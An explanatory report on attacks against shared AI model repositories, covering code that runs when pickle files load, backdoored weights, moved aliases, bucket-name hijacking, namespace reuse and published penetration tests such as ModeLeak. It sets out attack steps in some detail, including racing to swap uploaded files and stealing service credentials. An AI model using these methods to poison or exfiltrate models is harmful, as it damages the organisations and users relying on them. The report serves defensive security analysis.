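# Attacks on shared model repositories: how one compromise can poison or expose an organisation's other AI models

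## How organisations store, share and reuse AI models

A model repository is a shared store from which people and programs load AI models. Some repositories are public hubs, the largest of which belongs to the company Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) counted about 2.1 million models there. Other repositories are internal, and an organisation's teams use them to pass models to each other and to the applications that depend on them. Organisations share models because adapting an existing one is much cheaper than training one from scratch, but sharing also makes many systems depend on the same files. Anyone who can alter those files can corrupt the systems that load them, and may be able to use those systems' access to copy proprietary models out of the organisation.

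### From the training run to production

Suppose an insurer wants a model that sorts claims letters by urgency. A data scientist writes the training code in a notebook, a document that combines code with its results, and runs the heavy computation on rented cloud machines. Training adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input. At the end, the training job saves the weights to cloud storage with a description of the architecture, which covers the number of layers, their sizes and what each one computes. Both parts are necessary. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the manual page for its widely used Transformers library, calls the architecture the model's skeleton, and a skeleton with random weights produces nothing useful.

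Most training runs are failures or near misses, and their output stays in storage. Models from the successful runs go into a model registry, an internal repository that also records each model's versions and which of them the organisation has approved for use. Hawkins, a member of IBM's X-Force Red security team, treats the notebook, cloud compute, storage and registry as four separate targets in *Becoming the trainer*, a study of attacks on training infrastructure. They are different systems and often have different passwords.

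The open-source registry MLflow keeps a typical set of records. A registered model has a name, and each model added under that name gets the next version number. The record links each version to the run that produced it and can carry tags, such as a note that the version passed its checks before deployment. The model files may be stored elsewhere. In the registry that Databricks sells as part of its data platform, the entry for a version includes its number, the user who created it and the cloud location of the files. Sample code in Google Cloud's Japanese guide to model version aliases registers a version by giving the location of the files and the name of a container image, a package holding the serving program and the software it needs to run. So "version 7" of the insurer's model may be a database entry with two pointers, one to the weights and one to a program that will load them.

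Applications often request a model by an alias instead of a version number such as 7. An alias is a name that points to one version and can later be pointed to another. MLflow's example is "champion"; the insurer might use "production". When version 8 does better in testing, a colleague moves the alias, and the claims application gets version 8 the next time it loads the model, with no change to its code. If version 8 misbehaves, the colleague moves the alias back. Some registries also supply a version when the caller names none. Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* explains that its registry then uses the version with the default alias. Aliases are convenient, but whoever can move one decides which version runs in every application that uses it.

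### Four permissions

Four different things that a person or program might be allowed to do with a model matter here:

- Read it, which means downloading the files. For a proprietary model this is the whole asset, since anyone who can read the weights can keep a copy.
- Write it, by adding a version or by changing files already in storage.
- Approve it for use, usually by moving an alias or setting a tag that the deployment system checks.
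- Run it under a service identity, the account under which a program runs and which determines what that program may read or change. The insurer's serving program has to read the claims model and the incoming letters. It has no need to read the fraud model, but its account may allow it to.

Real products don't divide permissions this neatly. In Microsoft's guide to the Databricks registry, a single privilege covers both loading and deploying a model, and only the model's owner can add a version or set an alias, so an account that can submit a new version of the claims model can also put it into production. Databricks' published privilege list now has a separate right to create model versions, which should let an organisation give a training job that right without making it the owner. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* cites read-only access to production models for data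 scientists as an example of what its controls can enforce. MLflow describes role-based access control as part of a managed service or a backend such as Databricks, so a team that runs the open-source version on its own server shouldn't assume it has the same protection.

Keeping a model's registry record separate from its files creates a more awkward problem. On Amazon's SageMaker platform, Hawkins replaced a registered model's files using an account that could write to storage but only read the registry. The registry's approval rules did not prevent this, because the entry still pointed to the same location and only the files there had changed. An organisation can therefore lock down its registry and still have storage settings that let someone replace the model files.

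### Why loading a model can run code

For a long time, the usual format for model files was closer to a program than to plain data. Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file, became the common format for models because it was already there and could save almost anything. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. Some instructions create simple values such as numbers and lists. Others import a function by name and call it with arguments taken from the file. The format needs this ability because rebuilding a complicated object often means calling the function that builds it. But pickle by itself places almost no restriction on which function the file names, so whoever writes the file can choose code that runs during loading, before anybody has given the model an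 input.

In *pickle*, the Python module's official documentation, Kerr and Warsaw warn readers never to unpickle data that somebody could have tampered with. That includes any pickled model in a shared repository that an attacker can write to.

Safetensors is the main alternative. Hugging Face designed it to hold only weights and metadata. According to Hugging Face's developer documentation, a safetensors file consists of eight bytes giving the length of a header, the header itself, which is plain JSON text describing each block of numbers, and then the numbers. The file contains no instructions for a program to carry out and no functions for it to call. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that outside security auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution, though they found some imprecision in the specification.

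According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on the company's hub, and the Transformers library uses the safetensors file when a repository has one. Kellas and colleagues still found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. Hugging Face considered banning pickle but instead permits the files, scans them, labels suspicious ones and advises against using any pickle files in production.

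Changing the file format of the weights doesn't remove the risk, because a repository can also contain code. A loading library can build any architecture it already supports from a configuration file. But if a research group invents a new kind of layer, the library has no code for it, so the group ships Python files with the weights, and the library imports and runs them as it sets up the model. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. That is a small share, but their worked example is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025. The shipped code runs with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine, even if the weights are in safetensors files.

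Transformers requires the user to turn on a setting called `trust_remote_code` before it runs a repository's code. Hugging Face also recommends specifying a fixed revision of the repository, so that the code a server loads is the same code someone reviewed. The setting protects users only to the extent that the library enforces it. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a since-fixed bug in Diffusers, Hugging Face's image-generation library, that let a repository's code run without the user's permission. The CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes a milder problem. Affected versions of Transformers copied one of the repository's Python files to the local disk before asking for consent. The library still didn't run the file without permission, but the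 copy stayed in the cache after a refusal, and a later load that the user did trust might use it.

Safetensors also does not protect against malicious changes to a model's weights. An attacker can alter the weights to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and save them in a valid safetensors file.

### How one model becomes another

Few organisations train a model from random weights. The insurer would more likely adapt an existing language model, which would make its claims sorter a derived model. There are five common ways to produce one.

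Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new examples, here perhaps a few thousand claims letters that staff have already sorted. It produces a complete new set of weights, most of them close to the old ones.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a base model for one task without changing the base model's own weights. The most common kind is the low-rank adapter. For example, a layer's weights might form a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$, which has about 16.8 million numbers. Training keeps $W$ fixed and learns two thin matrices, $B$ with 16 columns and $A$ with 16 rows, and the adapted layer uses $W + BA$. The adapter for that layer has 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as $W$. An adapter doesn't work without its base model, so an application that uses one depends on two sets of weights, which may have different owners.

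Merging combines the weights of several models or adapters into one, most simply by averaging them, in the hope that the result keeps the skills of each. Any of the merged models or adapters may come from a stranger. *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026) reports a merge of publicly available adapters for eight tasks on one base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the weights to roughly a quarter of their size, and the rounding changes almost every weight slightly.

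The last way is to train a new model on another model's outputs. The insurer could have a large model sort 100,000 letters and then train a small one to give the same answers. The small model learns the large one's behaviour without receiving any of its weights, and the two needn't have the same architecture.

According to Hugging Face's guide *Model Cards*, the description file that accompanies each model on its hub can link to the base model and record one of four relationships to it: fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized version. The file has no option for a model trained on another model's outputs, so that dependence can easily go unrecorded.

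Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used those links to draw the family trees of 1.86 million models. One language model from IBM, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from the base, five as fine-tunes and 13 as quantized versions, and only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. Merges were much rarer than the other kinds of link. The choice of parent has since become more concentrated. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations by February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. These figures show that one popular base can have many models downstream of it, though they describe a public hub, and an insurer's internal registry may look quite different.

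### Corruption, theft and the starting assumption

One goal an attacker might have is to corrupt other models and the systems that use them. A poisoned model is one whose files or weights an attacker has altered to cause harm. Code that runs when the model is loaded acts under the service identity of the program that loaded it, and may be able to overwrite other models. Altered weights may pass into derived models. How far the damage spreads depends on who loads the model and what their accounts can access.

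Attackers can also steal models. Copying data or models out of an organisation without permission is called exfiltration. According to Hawkins, a competitor can fine-tune a stolen model instead of paying for its own training, and a fraudster can study a stolen fraud detector at leisure to find inputs that it misses. Passwords left in the files may also give the thief access to other systems. Theft requires only read access, which an attacker with write access can gain by hiding code in a model, because that code can read whatever the program that loads the model can read.

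The starting assumption is that the attacker can already write to the repository. Siddiq and colleagues assume much the same, and one of their two adversaries is an outsider who has hijacked a reputable maintainer's account. Hawkins's attacks also start with valid credentials, which attackers commonly find on file shares, internal wikis, staff workstations or public code sites. An employee with ordinary write access already meets the assumption.

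## Threat analysis: what write access to shared models puts at risk

An attacker who can write to the insurer's repository can damage the models in it. Whether the attacker can reach anything else depends on what other systems take from the repository, which can spread the harm in four ways. A program may load a file that contains malicious code. Teams may build derived models on altered weights. The attacker may move an alias so applications pick up a different version. Other models may learn from a tampered model's outputs or scores.

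### How permission to write becomes permission to read

Code that runs on loading is the most worrying of these, because it gives the attacker permissions that nobody granted. Suppose the attacker has stolen an account that can add versions of the claims model but can't open the fraud model. The attacker hides code in a new version, and when the serving program loads it, the code runs under that program's service identity. If that identity can read the whole storage area, the code can read the fraud model and send it out. Poisoning one model can therefore let an attacker steal another.

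More generally, let $L(m)$ be the set of service identities under which programs load model $m$, and let $R(s)$ be everything that identity $s$ can read. If loading $m$ can run code, then an attacker who can write to $m$ can read, on top of what their own account allows, up to

$$\bigcup_{s \in L(m)} R(s).$$

When an attacker steals an account with write access to one model, the exposure depends on which programs load that model and what each of them can read. An administrator who checks only the account's permissions may conclude that little is at stake.

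If one of those identities can also write to a second model, the attacker can reach the programs that load that model and repeat the step. Security specialists call this lateral movement, which means using access to one system to reach others in the same organisation. Training machines are particularly useful for it because, as Hawkins points out, their environment variables frequently include credentials for other training infrastructure and for company data stores. Any program running on the machine can read these settings, including the attacker's code.

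The theft works only if loading the model can run code, either from a format such as pickle or from Python files that the loader accepts, and the machine has some way to send data out. Both conditions can be met in practice. In Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak*, researchers used one malicious model to copy others from a test project on Google's Vertex AI platform, by exploiting flaws that Google has since fixed.

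### Routes that need no malicious code

An attacker can also change only the weights, which the safetensors format does not prevent. When another team fine-tunes the model, most weights stay close to their altered values, so a backdoor may survive. If the team trains an adapter instead, the altered weights remain exactly as the attacker left them, although the adapter may change how the model behaves. Averaging the tampered model with one clean model halves the alteration to each weight, and the backdoor may or may not still work.

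Altered weights change a model's answers but can't open a file or a network connection by themselves, so the harm depends on what people and programs do with those answers. If the claims sorter only orders a queue for staff to read, a backdoor might delay some letters. But when an application lets a model operate software tools, an attacker could use a backdoor to misuse anything those tools can reach.

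An attacker can move an alias without tampering with any file. They could point "production" at version 3 of the fraud model, which the insurer withdrew because it missed a common kind of fraud. Every application that requests "production" would then get version 3 at its next load. A check of the files would find nothing wrong, since version 3 is what the insurer's staff built and once approved. A colleague can undo the change in a moment, but its effects can last longer because training jobs can use aliases too. If a fine-tuning job starts from whichever version "production" points to that night, changing the alias for an hour can leave behind a derived model that stays in use for months.

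The last route is through training data. If an attacker has altered the large model that sorts the insurer's 100,000 letters so that it marks every letter from one repair firm as urgent, the small model trained on its answers will probably learn that rule along with the legitimate ones. In some kinds of training, one model rates another's answers and the second is trained to earn high ratings, so an attacker who controls the ratings can influence what the second model learns. A hidden behaviour with a rare trigger is harder to pass on through the large model's answers, because the small model gets no direct example of it if the trigger never appears in the 100,000 letters.

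Hugging Face's description files have no option for this relationship, so someone tracing affected models through the recorded links can easily miss it.

### Counting the dependents

To estimate the damage from a tampered model, an organisation needs to know which models and applications depend on it. A dependency graph records this. It has a point for every model and application, and an arrow, called an edge, from A to B when B loads A, derives from it or trains on its outputs. The dependents of A are all the points reachable from A by following the arrows. An application that loads a model by alias has an edge from whichever version the alias refers to at the time, so moving the alias to another version changes the graph.

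Take an invented example. One base model has four fine-tuned models, and three applications load each of those. The base model has 4 + 12 = 16 dependents. Suppose that an attacker alters the base model's weights before anyone fine-tunes it, and that the tampering survives each fine-tuning with probability 0.6. If the applications load the fine-tuned models unchanged, the expected number of affected dependents is

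$$4 \times 0.6 + 12 \times 0.6 = 2.4 + 7.2 = 9.6.$$

The actual number damaged can be far from that average. It is always 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16, because each fine-tuned model and its three applications are damaged or spared together. If the four fine-tunings are independent, the chance that the tampering dies out in all of them is $0.4^4$, or just under 3%. If all four teams use the same data and settings, the tampering may survive in all four models or in none. In that case, there is a 40% chance of no damage and a 60% chance of damage to all 16. The expected number is 9.6 either way. The 0.6 chance of survival is made up, and only laboratory experiments can supply a realistic value.

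Malicious code needs a different count, because it runs in any program that loads the tampered file itself, if the loader permits it. In the example, those programs are the four fine-tuning jobs, and all four count because the code doesn't have to survive fine-tuning to run. The applications load new files that those jobs wrote. A training library normally writes the weights afresh, so code hidden in the base model's file doesn't usually carry over. But each job must be able to save its results, so the attacker's code can tamper with them as they are saved, which puts all 16 dependents within reach.

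If the four teams train adapters instead, all 12 applications would open the tampered file directly, because an application that uses an adapter also loads the base model. Adapters save a lot of storage by letting many applications share one base file, but this sharing also exposes more applications if that file is tampered with.

A fine-tuned model that a team made before the attack inherits nothing from it. An organisation can therefore rule out many derived models if it knows when someone altered the base model and when each derived model was made. Without those dates, it has to suspect all of them.

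*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traces the fine-tuned models, public code and hosted applications that referred to 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged as unsafe by a security scanner. One of the flagged models, a sentiment classifier, had 24 fine-tuned models and appeared in 82 applications and 449 code repositories. Only four of the 24 fine-tuned models had moved to safetensors.

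Only 136 of the flagged models, or 0.8%, were recorded as the base for another model. Those 136 had 419 fine-tuned models between them, and the four most prominent cases had 100, 50, 32 and 24, almost half the total. An even tree like the one in the invented example is therefore unusual, and the damage from a tampered model depends heavily on which model the attacker picks.

These figures measure exposure, not harm. A scanner's flag doesn't prove that somebody planted malicious code, and a program may name a model without ever loading it. As Nguyen and colleagues say, a flagged file that nobody loads poses little practical risk. The most mentioned model in their data was a Hugging Face test file that developers use mainly in automated software checks. The study also relied on links that model owners had declared, so it may have missed some descendants.

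### How long it takes to steal a model

A thief who can read a model still has to get it out of the building, and its size determines how long that takes. Consider a language model with 70 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, each, the file is 140 GB. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes

$$\frac{70 \times 10^{9} \times 16 \text{ bits}}{100 \times 10^{6} \text{ bits per second}} = 11{,}200 \text{ seconds},$$

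or about 3.1 hours. A copy compressed to 4 bits per parameter would take about 47 minutes.

An adapter for the same model is far smaller. Suppose the model has 80 layers and the adapter modifies two matrices in each, one 8,192 by 8,192 and the other 8,192 by 1,024. At rank 16, the width of the thin matrices in the earlier example, the adapter needs 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 parameters for the first matrix and 16 × (8,192 + 1,024) = 147,456 for the second, or about 33 million over all 80 layers. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter is about 66 MB and transfers over the same connection in about 5 seconds.

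Someone should notice if a server that normally sends short replies transmits at full speed for three hours. A five-second transfer would probably go unnoticed, since 66 MB is the size of a few dozen photographs.

### What an adapter is worth

To run a stolen adapter, a thief also needs the base model it was trained on, because training fitted the adapter to that model's weights.

The value of a stolen adapter depends on whether the thief can get the base model. If the insurer adapted an open model, the thief can download the same one for free, and the 66 MB adapter file contains everything that made the insurer's version different. The thief gets the result of the insurer's data collection, labelling and testing without paying for it. If the base model is proprietary and the thief has no copy, the adapter is worth much less until someone steals or publishes the base. An organisation that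 keeps both in one repository may lose both at once.

Palo Alto Networks warns that stolen adapters could also expose sensitive information from fine-tuning. A model trained on the same few thousand letters several times may have memorised parts of them, and may repeat names or whole sentences if prompted suitably. A thief who has the base model can also compare its behaviour with and without the adapter. If the adapter makes the model assign a far higher probability to one letter than to similar letters, that letter was probably in the training set. If the letter is about a medical claim, just knowing it was there could breach someone's privacy.

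The adapter's small size doesn't rule out memorisation of its training letters, so it makes sense to guard it as carefully as the letters themselves. Five thousand letters of 2,000 characters each come to about 10 MB of plain text, much less than the adapter's 66 MB. This doesn't show that the adapter stores the letters, and a well-trained one should mostly learn general patterns.

### How MITRE classifies these attacks

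*ATLAS* (2020), which the American non-profit MITRE continues to update, is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It separates tactics, the attacker's goals at each stage, from techniques, the methods for achieving them. A single attack on a repository can involve several tactics. MITRE lists model registries under lateral movement, among the systems that attackers may move towards. It lists model repositories under collection, the stage at which attackers gather what they want, and treats exfiltration as a separate tactic.

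Three of MITRE's techniques are especially relevant. *AI Supply Chain Compromise* covers attackers who get in through the AI-specific components an organisation relies on, including the model itself. *Manipulate AI Model* covers altered weights, altered architectures and embedded malware. *AI Artifacts* is the closest match to a poisoned repository. It covers models or data that contain malicious commands and may affect the many systems that pull them from a registry.

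These categories give teams a common language, and according to TechInformed, supply-chain guidance from the US National Security Agency and its allies refers to ATLAS in this way. They are less useful for estimating damage, because malicious code and altered weights both count as manipulating a model but spread through the dependency graph quite differently. A moved alias fits the definition poorly because the attacker hasn't manipulated any model, so a team that used only these three entries as a checklist could overlook it.

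ATLAS also grades the maturity of each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. PromptRiskDB, an independent website that reproduces ATLAS records, lists supply chain compromise as realized, the highest grade, and poisoning a model's weights as demonstrated, one step lower. So the evidence seems stronger for compromised supply chains in general than for the subtler attack on weights.

### How RAND grades attackers and defences

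*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines what it would take to stop someone stealing the most advanced models. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 methods of attack and estimated how likely each would be to succeed for five classes of attacker. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives the scores for three methods relevant to shared repositories.

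| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Budget limit (US dollars) | Using exposed credentials | Finding less secure copies | Compromising the AI supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person, several days | 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | 10,000 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months; an insider has fewer resources but more access | 1 million | 4 | 3 | 4 |
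| OC4, leading state-level institution | 100 people, one year | 10 million | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000 people, several years | 1 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. They assume an average technology company with only basic security, and they count an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more work remains. Most of the experts agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about the AI-specific methods, including supply chain compromise, so the difference between a 4 and a 5 in the last column shouldn't carry much weight. The difference between the columns for an amateur is more informative. Even an amateur has roughly a 50% chance of succeeding with exposed credentials, which suggests that getting write access may often be easier than using it in a sophisticated way.

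RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each intended to stop the attacker class with the same number. SL1 consists of ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication, access logs and giving each account only the access it needs. At SL2, the organisation keeps weights only on servers and tracks copies. SL3 restricts the weights to central storage and lets authorised users work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave. SL5 keeps all weights except those in production use on a completely isolated network. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5.

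SL3 is the most relevant level for defending against an attacker who already has write access. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Someone with a stolen employee account looks much like an insider, and RAND expects the measures against insiders to help against them too. An organisation could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and still have little defence against an attacker with write access.

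The framework has two limits when applied to a shared repository. It covers only theft, not model integrity, although RAND acknowledges that manipulating a model can be a step towards stealing weights. It also assumes very large models, whose size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice, whereas an insurer's adapters are much smaller.

Later work has filled part of the gap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary standard for RAND's highest security level. It protects integrity and availability as well as secrecy, and its protected assets include any inputs that an attacker could use to poison a model. Its limit on outgoing traffic depends on models being much larger than the outputs that legitimately leave, and Thiergart and colleagues say that other controls are necessary where they aren't. RAND has also extended its approach to research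 know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which identifies 44 methods of attack and again proposes five levels. Know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so an organisation that secures its weights may still expose how it made them.

### How often attacks happen

This analysis cannot establish how often model repositories are attacked. A dependency graph shows what an attack could reach, and RAND's scores estimate the chance that one attempt succeeds, but the number of successful attacks also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and attempts are independent, an organisation that faces one attempt has a 30% chance of a breach, while one that faces five has an 83% chance.

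The number of entries in ATLAS is also a poor guide to how common attacks are. When Trend Micro submitted its own case study, it reported that MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020. These are cases that somebody discovered, wrote up and submitted, and some describe researchers' demonstrations rather than real attacks. A technique can also be graded "realized" without being common.

The small number of public cases does not show that the risk is low. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. They were describing state operations in general, so their accounts give no rate for model repositories, but they do suggest that any count of known cases will be too low, particularly for the most capable attackers.

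## Penetration tests: from one malicious model to the others on a platform

In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. Such a test can show which account a platform runs a model under and what that account can read. Since 2024, security companies have published several tests of commercial AI platforms. In some of them, the testers needed only one malicious model to copy other models.

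### A read-only account that could copy every deployed model

The most detailed example is ModeLeak, a study of Google's Vertex AI platform by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. Google had fixed the two flaws the study describes by November 2024 (The Hacker News, 2024).

The first flaw concerned deployment. The researchers imagined a data scientist finding a model in a public repository, importing it into the company's registry and deploying it. They played both the attacker and the data scientist in their own test project. They trained an ordinary model on the platform and exported it. Besides the weights, the export contained a file that specified the container image for running the model. They changed the file to specify an image they had built, then imported the model again and deployed it. The platform ran their program.

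Like the insurer's "version 7", the registered model pointed to both weights and a program. The researchers changed only the program, so their malicious code didn't depend on a pickle file, and requiring weights to be in safetensors format would not have stopped them.

Google runs a customer's deployed models in a tenant project, a separate cloud project that Google owns and manages. The researchers' program ran there under a service account called `custom-online-prediction`. The account had read-only permissions, and every attempt to create, update or delete things with it failed. But the researchers could use it to list the project's three clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers, and to see models that other teams had deployed from the same test project. Google kept each deployment's container image in a separate repository, but the account could read all of them, so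 the researchers copied the images out.

Google's web console disabled the export button for fine-tuned language models, but the read-only account could still copy their adapters from the tenant project's buckets, the named areas where Google's cloud stores files. The buckets held the files of every deployed model, and the researchers used the ID numbers in the bucket paths to work out which registered model each set of files belonged to.

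In the earlier notation, $R(s)$ for this serving account included every deployed model in the project, so anyone with permission to deploy one model could in effect copy all the others.

ModeLeak demonstrated only theft. The malicious model copied the others and left them unchanged, so Palo Alto Networks' name for the risk, "model-to-model infection", is misleading. Techzine's *Vertex AI vulnerabilities left Google customers exposed* reported that attackers could replace customers' models with malicious ones, which the test didn't show. The test also didn't show one customer stealing from another, because all the copied models came from the researchers' own project. The researchers didn't report running the stolen adapters elsewhere, which would have required the base models.

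### A training job with write access to storage

The second ModeLeak flaw was in custom jobs, which let customers run their own code on Vertex AI to train or tune a model. The code ran with the permissions of a service agent instead of those of the person who submitted it. A service agent is an account that Google creates and manages so that its services can work inside a customer's project. This one could create storage buckets, read, change or delete any bucket in the project, and access all the tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Anyone with permission to create a custom job could use that access.

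This flaw posed a potentially greater poisoning risk than the first, because the account could have overwritten any model files kept in those buckets. The researchers listed the write permissions but described only finding, reading and exporting data, so poisoning by this route was plausible but not demonstrated. To exploit this flaw, an attacker needed an account that could already create jobs in the project, whereas the deployment flaw required someone in the organisation to deploy a bad model.

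Google fixed these two flaws, but later researchers found other ways to reach similarly powerful accounts. In *Double Agent*, a study for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) examined Vertex AI's support for Ray, a library that spreads computation over many machines. A user with only the platform's read-only "Viewer" role could take full control of the main machine in a Ray cluster. From there, the user could obtain credentials for the same service agent that ran custom jobs and use them to read and write storage buckets. Google replied that the service was "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team.

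Unit 42's *Double Agents* (March 2026) found a related problem with AI agents, programs that let a model use software tools. An agent deployed on Vertex AI ran by default under an account that could read all the storage in the customer's project. Google responded by documenting these accounts more clearly and advising customers to use their own service account with narrower permissions. It also confirmed that the agent's account could not alter Google's production container images. Altering them would have let an attacker reach other customers.

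The underlying cause is that Vertex AI gives its service accounts broad access by default. This is probably convenient, since a training service that can open any bucket works wherever a customer stores the data. But anyone who can get code to run under such an account gains the same access.

### Replacing a model between upload and deployment

In the tests described so far, the attacker needed either an account in the victim's project or a victim who deployed a bad model. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), another Unit 42 study, describes a flaw that let a complete outsider replace a legitimate model.

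When a developer uploads a model from a local computer, Google's Python library for Vertex AI first copies the files to a storage bucket, and the platform reads them from there. If the developer didn't specify a bucket, the library generated a name from the project's ID and the region. Bucket names are unique across Google's cloud, so an attacker who knew the project ID could create a bucket with that name first. The library checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it uploaded the model to the attacker's bucket.

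The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the file before Vertex AI read it. In the test, an automated function did so in 1.4 seconds. The developer later deployed what appeared to be the model they had uploaded. Because the file was pickle-based, the attacker's code ran when the platform loaded it. The original file was 601 bytes and the replacement was 2,945, but no step in the upload compared the two files. A digest taken before the upload would have revealed the swap if the platform had checked it before loading the file.

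The code ran under `custom-online-prediction`, an account with the same name as the one in ModeLeak, and sent the account's temporary credentials to the researchers, who used them to read models from other deployments in the same tenant project, including one complete model with its trained weights. An outsider could therefore use one poisoned model to steal others. It isn't clear whether Google had left this access in place after ModeLeak or a later change had restored it.

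The attack worked only if the default bucket did not already exist in that region and the developer had not specified a bucket. A new project was therefore more exposed than one already using the default bucket.

Hadad found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library, the latest at the time of testing, and reported it to Google on March 5, 2026. Version 1.144.0, released on March 31, added a random string to the bucket name. Version 1.148.0 completed the fix on April 15 by checking who owned the bucket. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Unit 42 had seen no real attackers exploit the flaw, and that the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier that public catalogues use for known software flaws. Automated tools that look for these numbers may miss outdated copies of the library, which can be on laptops, in notebooks and in training pipelines as well as on production servers.

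Google had recently fixed a similar mistake in a different feature, Vertex AI Experiments. *CVE-2026-2473 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, describes how predictable bucket names in that feature also allowed outsiders to steal and poison models. The flaw affected versions from 1.21.0 up to but not including 1.133.0. If those numbers refer to the same Python library, as they appear to, the upload code still had an equivalent flaw at least six releases after the first fix.

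More such discoveries seem likely. Hadad used a large language model to search the library's code for cloud resources with predictable names, which attackers can also do, and reports that analysis that once took days is now much faster.

### Model names that change hands

The upload flaw existed because the library trusted a bucket's name without checking its owner. Trusting a model's name can cause the same problem. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), also from Unit 42, examines what happens on Hugging Face after a model's author deletes their account.

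A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of the author's name and the model's name. When an author deletes their account, somebody else can register the author's name and publish a different model under the old full name. Any program that requests the model by that name will then receive the new one.

If the original model has disappeared, programs that request it fail for a while, which may alert someone. Users get less warning if the model was transferred. Suppose a start-up moves its models to its buyer's account and then deletes its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update the code. But if a stranger registers the start-up's old name and uploads models with matching names, the redirects stop and users get the stranger's models without any interruption.

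Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Vertex AI and on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform. Both offer catalogues of models from Hugging Face, and both still listed models whose authors had left Hugging Face. The researchers registered an abandoned author name for each platform, uploaded a model containing code and deployed it from the catalogue. The code ran on both platforms. On Vertex AI, it ran in a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud environment. On Azure, it had the permissions of the endpoint, the service that answers requests to a deployed model, which gave the researchers a foothold in the customer's environment. They didn't report reading or changing any other models.

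Vertex AI had displayed a green check mark beside the abandoned models. The mark meant Google had verified that a model could be deployed, not that its author was still the same person.

The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register. Kaggle, Google's data science site, listed several vulnerable models. An internal registry that fetches models from Hugging Face by name can have the same vulnerability, and its users may never know that the models came from Hugging Face. The effect on someone loading a model is much like that of a moved alias, except that the attacker needs no access to the organisation.

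After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models whose authors had disappeared, and it now blocks deployment of those models. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote in September that anyone who fetches models by name alone was still at risk. Requesting a fixed revision avoids this risk, because the replacement repository doesn't contain that revision.

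### Shared machines at Hugging Face

Companies that host models for many customers often run them on shared machines, so keeping customers separate depends on how well the host isolates each model. The cloud security company Wiz tested this isolation at Hugging Face in 2024, starting with only the ability to upload a model.

The researchers uploaded a private copy of GPT-2, an older language model, with code hidden in its pickle file. They then made Hugging Face's servers load the file by using the company's Inference API, which lets people try a model without installing it. Hugging Face ran models on this service even if its scanner had flagged them.

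The code ran in a container on a cluster that Hugging Face rented from Amazon. The container should have had little access to anything else, but it could contact a service that supplies credentials to the host machine. The researchers used those credentials to take on the machine's identity within the cluster. They could then read the wider system's secrets, such as passwords and access keys. The weakness was a common default setting in Amazon's service, and Wiz had already included it in a public training exercise.

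Wiz's accounts differ on how far the researchers got. In the main write-up, they obtained secrets that could have given them access to other customers' models. According to an entry in Wiz's incident database, they gained access to other customers' models, applications and datasets. The main write-up is safer to rely on because it describes the steps in detail, and none of them involves opening another customer's model.

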